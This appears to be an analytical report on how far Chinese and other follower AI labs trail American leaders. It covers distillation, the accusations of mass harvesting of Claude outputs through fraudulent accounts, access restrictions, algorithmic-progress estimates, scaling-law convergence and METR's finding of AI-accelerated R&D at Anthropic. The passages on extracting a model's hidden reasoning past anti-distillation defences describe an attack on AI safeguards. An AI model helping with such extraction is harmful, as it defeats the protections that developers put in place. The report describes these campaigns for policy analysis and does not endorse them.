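The largest student kept at least 87 percent of the teacher's score on every test. The smallest did well only on MATH. It scored 34 percent on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

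How much compute distillation appears to save also depends on the test. Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimated that a model trained without a teacher would need several times as much compute in its main training run to match the students on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more to match them on MATH. Distillation aimed at popular tests may be one reason that public benchmarks overstate followers' abilities.

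Ho looked for broader evidence and found little. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models it distilled them from. People comparing anonymous answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling facts. Ho tentatively concluded that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

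In the base case, the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a threefold saving equals 5.7 months of growth (12 × log₁₀ 3) and a fivefold saving equals 8.4 months. These figures are close to an estimate from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy. In July 2026 he put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The difference of about six to nine months corresponds to a three- to sixfold saving. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Ho was working from a few benchmarks and Anthropic has an interest in a high figure.

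In the logistic model's base case, cutting the diffusion rate by 18 percent would eventually lengthen the lag from about 7 months to 12, and a 24 percent cut would lengthen it to 18 months. A cut of more than about 27 percent would put the follower below the threshold. But a year after a cut of 18 or 24 percent, the lag would still be only about 8 months. If leaders closed off distillation completely, benchmark results would barely show the effect at first.

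### What a teacher cannot supply

Lambert considers distillation useful mainly at the start of a long process. It can help a model begin to reason, or give it some initial ability in a field where American labs are far ahead, such as the research-level physics problems in the CritPt benchmark. The lab then has to produce and filter more data and train the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its own successes and failures. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute, because the model being trained needs feedback on what it would have done itself. Generating its own attempts takes most of the compute at this stage, so a lab that uses distillation still needs chips.

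Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less as labs do more reinforcement learning. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 was too new for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to have been trained on its outputs. Choosing a teacher is also hard. The teams behind the best public recipes for reasoning models have often found that a smaller, unexpected model teaches better than the strongest one, and that some teachers make a student worse. A follower needs its own researchers to find out which teachers work, so labs with more absorptive capacity gain more from distillation, as they do from other spillovers.

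*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese progress would not slow much if Chinese labs could no longer train on American models' outputs. In this account, the hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied practice tasks, checking answers reliably and keeping training stable, and each lab has to solve these itself. American labs buy their starting data from human experts through companies such as Scale AI and Mercor. Chinese labs could do the same in China, but training on a model's outputs is cheaper. The researcher has a stake in the argument, since Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs.

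DeepSeek's own experiment supports this view. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone and rewarded only for correct answers in the required format. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without any worked examples from people or other models at this stage. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with several thousand example answers. R1-Zero shows that a lab can train a model to reason without worked examples, but not that it can do so as quickly or cheaply as with them. R1-Zero was also built on DeepSeek's V3 base model, which had learned from a large collection of text that may have included other models' writing.

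The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers also warned that, in the longer term, too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on stronger labs' breakthroughs. In the logistic model, that would mean a higher c but a lower g.

### Accusations and replies

Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

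Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. By comparison, Olmo 3's training used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data.

The reported numbers then grew quickly. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) describes a June letter to two US senators about 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures for five of them. The figures cover different periods, so the table's last column converts them to daily averages.

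| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1,640,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

In two weeks of July, DeepSeek collected about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported in February, so Lambert's judgement that its use was negligible may no longer hold. But these counts don't show what the labs did with the answers. Anthropic linked accounts to labs using evidence such as IP addresses and payment patterns, most of which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for tighter chip controls, which would hold back its competitors.

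The US government has made similar accusations. In April, the White House science office described "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that the advisory listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

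China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges groundless the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, report that the ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique American companies also use, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Chen and Li also object that the advisory gave no evidence. The companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, and it did not respond to Reuters in November.

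The charge of a double standard has some merit. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. Distillation is not illegal in itself. The American complaint is about violations of those restrictions, the use of false accounts and, in some cases, what US officials regard as theft of intellectual property.

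Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Much of this evidence comes from Chinese researchers describing their own work, so it is harder to dismiss than Anthropic's accusations. The documents show the government encouraging distillation in general, but not telling companies to use American models.

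In July, American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended the technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Ho's several-fold saving is compatible with either view, because even with it, a lab that learned nothing else from the leader could still need several times more compute than it has.

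### How leaders restrict access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Chinese labs can buy access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. Chhabra said in July that every week Anthropic was closing millions of accounts that helped with distillation. Leading labs can also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, block requests that try to extract it, and limit customers who keep trying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that the company's newest measures cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent.

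Such a cut may still leave a determined lab with plenty of data. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, the low end of Lambert's range, Alibaba collected about 1.5 trillion tokens in three months. One percent of that is 15 billion, more than three times what DeepSeek needed to train its student models from R1. The remaining data may be less useful, though, because Anthropic's measures specifically protect the reasoning. A lab also needs new examples for each new field.

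Restrictions cost the leader money, since distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. Anthropic also urged other companies to build similar defences, because distillers can move to a less protected model. If one company blocks distillers and another doesn't, the second gets the revenue and followers can still train on its model's outputs, so each leader has a reason to leave the expense to its rivals.

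A leader could go further by reserving its best models for itself or chosen customers, which might also give its own research an advantage. Anthropic has done this in part. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, filters on Fable 5 redirect some cybersecurity and biology requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, although more than 95 percent of sessions never trigger them. In 2026, the US government also used export controls to temporarily limit foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling API access to its models, because too many customers depend on it.

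If a follower can learn a skill only from a leader's model, it will lag the leader in that skill by at least W + R, where W is the time the leader keeps the model private and R is the time the follower needs to collect answers, train and release. If W is two months and R is three, the minimum lag is five months. Each extra month of secrecy raises the minimum by a month, but the follower can shorten the lag by learning the skill through its own reinforcement learning.

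Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off from the leaders' models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs most, because large technology companies have data from their own products, such as ByteDance's video data. Lambert points out that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, and developers can run and modify them freely. After a cut-off, the best open-weight developer would lose its teacher, but the labs behind it could still train on its model's outputs.

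## Falling costs, diminishing returns and who gains from them

A follower with no access to its rivals' models or secrets could still reach a given level of capability more cheaply each year, because chips improve and many useful training methods become public. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two examples. Training a program to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The compute to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. But the leader's costs fall too, so cheaper training does not by itself narrow the gap.

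### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions:

performance = f(h(dollars spent on compute))

Here h converts dollars into computing operations, and f converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the compute needed for 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet about every nine months. Together these trends would cut the cost of reaching that accuracy about 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.8-fold yearly fall in the ImageNet example.

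Cheaper training lets more developers afford a given capability (the access effect). It also lets a developer train a more capable model on the same budget (the performance effect), so the largest spender can reach higher capabilities than before.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a follower spends $100 million, and a dollar buys four times as much effective compute each year. A capability that costs $1 billion today will cost $250 million in a year and $100 million in 20 months, when the follower can afford it. By then the leader's $1 billion will buy ten times as much effective compute as it does today, so the capability ratio will still be 10. If nothing else changes, the follower stays 20 months behind.

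Now suppose the leader also raises its spending 2.5-fold a year, so its effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the base case of the logistic model. The follower still spends $100 million.

| Year | Leader's training run | Capability ratio | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | $2.5 billion | 25 | 17 |
| 2 | $6.25 billion | 63 | 22 |

The lag starts at 12 months because a leader that grows tenfold a year passed the follower's current level more recently than a slower-growing leader would have. It then lengthens by almost five months a year, even though the effective compute of the follower's model grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, so a follower has to raise its spending very fast just to keep the gap from widening.

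In the simplest version of their model, Pilz and colleagues assume that spending is constant and that every developer benefits equally from better chips and methods. They expect the leaders' advantage to be larger in practice, because leaders have raised their spending faster than others and can keep some of their methods secret. A performance ceiling helps followers. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute hardly improves them, and a small developer's program is about as good as anyone's.

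### How fast an old capability gets cheaper

The size of the access effect depends on how fast the compute needed to match an old capability falls, a rate often called catch-up progress. Frontier progress, by contrast, is the gain that better methods bring to the largest training runs. Catch-up progress can be faster because followers know the result is possible and can use distillation. It is also easier to measure, since it requires only each model's release date, score and training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating what older methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with them.

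For years the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only the main training run, so it leaves out the later training that makes models good at reasoning. It also can't separate gains from better data from gains from better use of the same data.

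*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, measured how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it found the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median fall in compute was 16-fold a year. The average was almost 60-fold when weighted by the analyst's judgement of which scores had the best data.

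The individual lines ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute, by MIRI's estimate. Nobody's methods improved that much in a week, so the difference is mainly because xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. When MIRI's analyst removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that claim. His other objections are stronger. Newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, or to have seen the questions during training. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, so training compute no longer measures all the compute a capability requires.

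In one of MIRI's own checks, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. That is equivalent to a 40-fold fall in training compute in a year. But the newer model costs more to run because it writes many more tokens for each answer.

MIRI and Shah differed less in their forecasts. For the year to September 2026, MIRI's analyst expected the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold, and Shah expected it to fall about 13-fold. Shah also agreed that threefold was too low a figure for catch-up.

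The threefold estimate has a statistical problem of its own, which Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes. In a simplified form, the 2024 paper fits this equation:

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − b × year

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. β (beta) measures how much additional data lowers loss, and b measures how much loss falls each year with data held constant. The rate of progress is b ÷ β, the growth in data that would lower loss as much as a year of better methods. The equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods in any given year. If labs with better methods use less data because they need less to compete, large datasets will look less useful than they are, so the estimate of β will be too low and the estimate of progress too high. If the labs with the best methods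 also use the most data, both errors are reversed.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45 percent a year. The equation gave 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. In experiments that vary the data while keeping the method fixed, β is about 0.37. The 2024 paper's estimate was about 0.04, which suggests that the paper overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Taken literally, that correction would reduce the rate from threefold a year to about 13 percent a year.

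A rate that low is hard to believe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained with the same amount of compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad knowledge test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates from such comparisons that methods improved 2- to 5-fold a year. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and the 2024 paper attributes its low β to the size of the models in its data. The critique still shows that the threefold estimate could be wrong by a wide margin in either direction. It affects MIRI's method less, because that method compares models directly without estimating β.

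*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used both methods. The table compares the estimates, but their ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are confidence intervals and others show how much individual results varied.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
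| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median and weighted average | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that the 2024 paper, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a study of the prices of running models all give a rate of 3- to 4-fold a year. The three figures measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

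Much of the improvement may come from better data. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain this. It points to the billions of dollars that developers now spend on data, and to distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of another, often larger, model. In an early example, the small model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities after training with about 3 percent of the compute.

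Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives over 20,000 times, although the largest experiment used only about 10^18. If this pattern holds at the frontier, the leader gains more from some shared improvements than followers with smaller training runs do.

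These estimates translate into a lag. If a follower trains with 1/R of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls F-fold a year, then:

years to match the leader's present model = ln R ÷ ln F

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by 25 months if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, 12 months if it falls 10-fold, 10 if 16-fold and 7 if 60-fold. The best followers have trailed by five to eight months, which fits the fastest estimates best. But followers also raise their compute. If theirs grows 5-fold a year, as it does at the frontier, even the 3-fold estimate gives a lag of only about 10 months, so we can't tell from the measured lags which estimate is right.

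### The falling price of running a model

Developers also pay to run a model every time it answers. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

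In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less. This is an extreme case. If prices fell 13-fold a year, answers would be only about 47 times cheaper after 18 months. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score.

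Part of the fall in prices comes from competition and cheaper chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It then looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. The remaining improvement, from better methods, was about threefold a year.

Cheaper answers let followers serve customers with fewer chips, generate training data at lower cost, and pay less for a rival's answers if they distil. But a leader can also undercut its own older products, as OpenAI did in the GPQA example, where it made both models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten the leaders less than people think, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. That is probably right for customers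 who care mainly about price. Lower prices matter less to customers who want to run or modify a model themselves, which they can't do with a closed one.

### Does a growing budget buy a lasting lead?

In the example of the billion-dollar leader, the follower fell further behind in both effective compute and months. But a growing advantage in compute may matter less and less if each extra operation improves a model by less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this argument using loss. More exactly, loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. For a well-designed training run of C operations, they use:

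loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above 1.7 by 30 percent, so the first increase helps more than the second.

They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and methods. After t years:

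loss difference = B × (G^t × C₀)^(−α) − B × ((G × s)^t × C₀)^(−α)

B is 1,070, α (alpha) is 0.155, and C₀ is the 10^20 operations that $1,000 buys at the start. G is the yearly growth in the effective compute a dollar buys, which is 1.4 for chips times 2.8 for methods, or 3.92. The growing developer also raises its spending s-fold a year, with s = 3.57. These figures give:

| Years | Growing developer's budget | Loss, fixed budget | Loss, growing budget | Difference | Fixed-budget developer's lag in months |
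|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 | 6 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 | 17 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 | 29 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 58 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 | 116 |

The difference grows while the extra spending still buys large improvements, and shrinks once both developers are close to 1.7. It peaks at:

t = ln[ln(G × s) ÷ ln G] ÷ (α × ln s)

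With these values, the peak comes 3.3 years after the start. Neither B nor C₀ appears in the formula, so the peak would come just as soon with a starting budget of $1 million. The timing does depend on α. Gundlach and colleagues also try an older scaling law with α = 0.057, which puts the peak about a decade after the start.

The last column of the table shows that the developers converge only in loss, not in time. The developer with the fixed budget falls almost six months further behind every year, because the growing developer reaches each new level of compute before it by a wider margin. After ten years, the fixed-budget model is nearly five years behind, but its loss is only 0.09 higher. Whether the lead has lasted therefore depends on whether such small differences in loss matter.

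Small differences in loss may matter a good deal. Gundlach and colleagues note that only a small share of text involves elementary arithmetic, so a model that learns this useful skill improves its average loss only slightly. They also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell, with 95 percent confidence, which of two models predicts text better. With the figures in the table, the judge would need about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and still only about 220 after 20 years.

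The argument assumes that every developer benefits equally from better methods, but leaders keep some methods secret and some methods help large runs more. It also assumes that the leader's spending grows at a constant rate for as long as the model runs. After 20 years that spending would roughly equal the annual output of the world economy, so the later rows can't describe a real company. If the leader stopped raising its spending, the difference in loss would still shrink and the lag would stop growing.

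The assumption that least fits current AI development is that models learn only to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning can teach models to solve problems in ways that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result applies to such training, or to contests in which each side looks for situations its opponent handles badly.

The evidence on real models is mixed. On a hard multiple-choice test, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have come close to the best models at any price, as Gundlach and colleagues predicted. But when they compared open models of a fixed size with the best models, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, though they consider those data inconclusive.

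### Percentage scores and task lengths

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the 2025 paper, works out which measures of performance converge in this way. It considers any measure that rises smoothly with effective compute, and compares two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. It proves two results about the long run.

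If the measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the difference between the developers always shrinks to zero, because both approach the limit and the faster one only gets there first.

If a measure has no upper limit and grows fairly regularly, the difference shrinks to zero only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. For a measure equal to ln C, the difference between the two developers in the loss example would be t × ln s, which grows forever. For ln(ln C), the difference settles at ln[ln(G × s) ÷ ln G], or 0.66. Log log C grows so slowly that going from 10^20 to 10^40 operations raises it only from 3.83 to 4.52. In practice, nearly any measure without a ceiling that people care about will therefore show a lasting gap.

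Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with the length of task that a model can complete half the time, as measured by the testing organisation METR. They assume that a frontier developer and a developer with a fixed budget are level at GPT-4's release in March 2023. The frontier developer's task length then doubles every seven months, while the other developer follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed. The table shows the results.

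| Years after GPT-4 | Task length, frontier | Task length, fixed budget | Success on a one-hour task, frontier | Success on a one-hour task, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 120 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

The gap in success on one-hour tasks widens to 33 points and then shrinks to under 3, while the gap in task length keeps growing, from less than an hour to about seven years of full-time work. Yet both gaps are between the same two developers, and the lag between them is the same on either measure, growing by more than five months a year. Fogelson and colleagues present these figures as an illustration, not a forecast.

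Many measures with a ceiling have a closely related measure without one. A chess program can't win more than 100 percent of its games against human champions, and a program on a cheap phone now comes close to that, but a program's strength relative to other programs can keep rising. Similarly, a model that makes one error in a thousand tasks scores only 0.9 percentage points higher than one that makes one in a hundred, but a user who checks every result will find a tenth as many mistakes. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues used, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, so a lab that spends heavily can stay ahead on reliability for a long time.

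Whether a published gap grows or shrinks can depend on the measure. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so it has no ceiling, and a leader whose compute grows faster than a follower's should pull further ahead on it. The percentage gaps in press reports can keep shrinking at the same time, as noted earlier.

### Where extra spending keeps paying

The two theorems concern the distant future, but a gap on a measure with a ceiling usually widens before it narrows. On one-hour tasks in the illustration, the fixed-budget developer falls further behind for about three and a half years. Companies can win or lose markets in that time, so convergence may come too late to help the follower. Pilz and colleagues add that an early leader may stay ahead even after its rivals' models are as good, because it has already attracted customers and built up scale.

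If leaders kept more of their methods secret, a follower's effective compute would grow more slowly, delaying convergence further. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the long-run results still hold as long as some progress reaches everyone, because the follower would still approach any ceiling. The conclusions would also hold if spending grew more slowly, following a power law instead of an exponential.

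Neither theorem covers contests in which only rank matters. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a leader ahead by a fraction of a point still wins it, even if every model scores above 99 percent. In trading and litigation, too, a small advantage over an opponent can be worth a great deal.

Most real follower labs also don't have fixed budgets like the developers in these models. Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta have all increased their spending. If a follower's spending grows as fast as the leader's, the capability ratio stays constant, and so does the gap on any measure that rises with the logarithm of compute. The gap in task length still grows, because task length is proportional to a power of compute. The models in this section therefore apply most directly to universities, small companies and labs that can no longer raise money, and to Chinese labs only if they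 can't get enough chips.

How long leaders can keep outspending followers depends on what customers will pay for. A company sorting support requests does not need a model that can work alone for a month, and it will switch to a cheaper model once one is accurate enough. A company designing a drug may pay for the best model available every year. Fogelson and colleagues expect capabilities to spread widely in some fields and stay concentrated in others. They regard revenue as a particularly important measure of capability, since a leader can keep increasing its compute exponentially only while its income grows fast enough to pay for it.

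## When a lead can grow instead of shrink

The catch-up models so far assume that the leader's growth doesn't depend on the size of its lead. In practice, a lead can help the leader grow faster, because better AI models speed up the research that produces the next ones and bring in revenue that pays for more compute. If these effects are strong enough, the lead grows instead of shrinking.

### The condition for a growing lead

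Let the gap be the natural logarithm of the capability ratio. It is 0 when two labs are level and 0.69 when the leader has twice the follower's effective compute. A wider gap speeds up the follower, which has more to learn. It also speeds up the leader, which has better research tools and more money than the follower. In the simplest form:

change in the gap per year = (s − d) × gap

Here d is the rate at which the follower closes the gap by learning, and s is the strength of self-reinforcement, the extra growth that each unit of gap gives the leader. The lead shrinks if d is larger than s. If s is larger, the lead grows, and it grows faster as it widens. With d = 0.5, the gap halves every three and a half years if s = 0.3 and doubles in the same time if s = 0.7. The size of the initial lead does not affect whether it grows or shrinks, so even a lab that is only 5 percent ahead will eventually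 pull away if s exceeds d.

Revenue can raise s. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Secrecy affects both sides of the formula, because a leader that keeps its strongest models in-house can use them for its own research while its rivals have less to learn from.

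The logistic model from earlier in the report shows how a growing lead would look from outside. In its base case, the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year. Suppose AI help doubles the leader's exponential growth rate, so that it grows a hundredfold a year, while the follower's own research and learning do not change.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Capability ratio | Lag in months |
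|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 30 | 8.8 |
| 24 | 200 | 13.9 |

The lag shrinks slightly over the first half-year, although the ratio almost triples. Even if the leader returned to its old pace after a year, the ratio would take about 21 months to fall from 30 to 17. This is an extreme case because followers can use AI in their research too.

### What METR found at Anthropic

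The best evidence that a leader's own models now speed up its progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

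METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

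The estimate depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who track releases may therefore notice an acceleration late.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Other factors probably mattered more when the speed-up began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might.

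The evidence has several weaknesses. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

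Readers also can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but readers can't verify this. According to METR, Anthropic said it withheld the details because they were confidential and could help rival developers move faster. If they could, withholding them lowers d.

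Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR used figures from the private version of that report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended filing to go public that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

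### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

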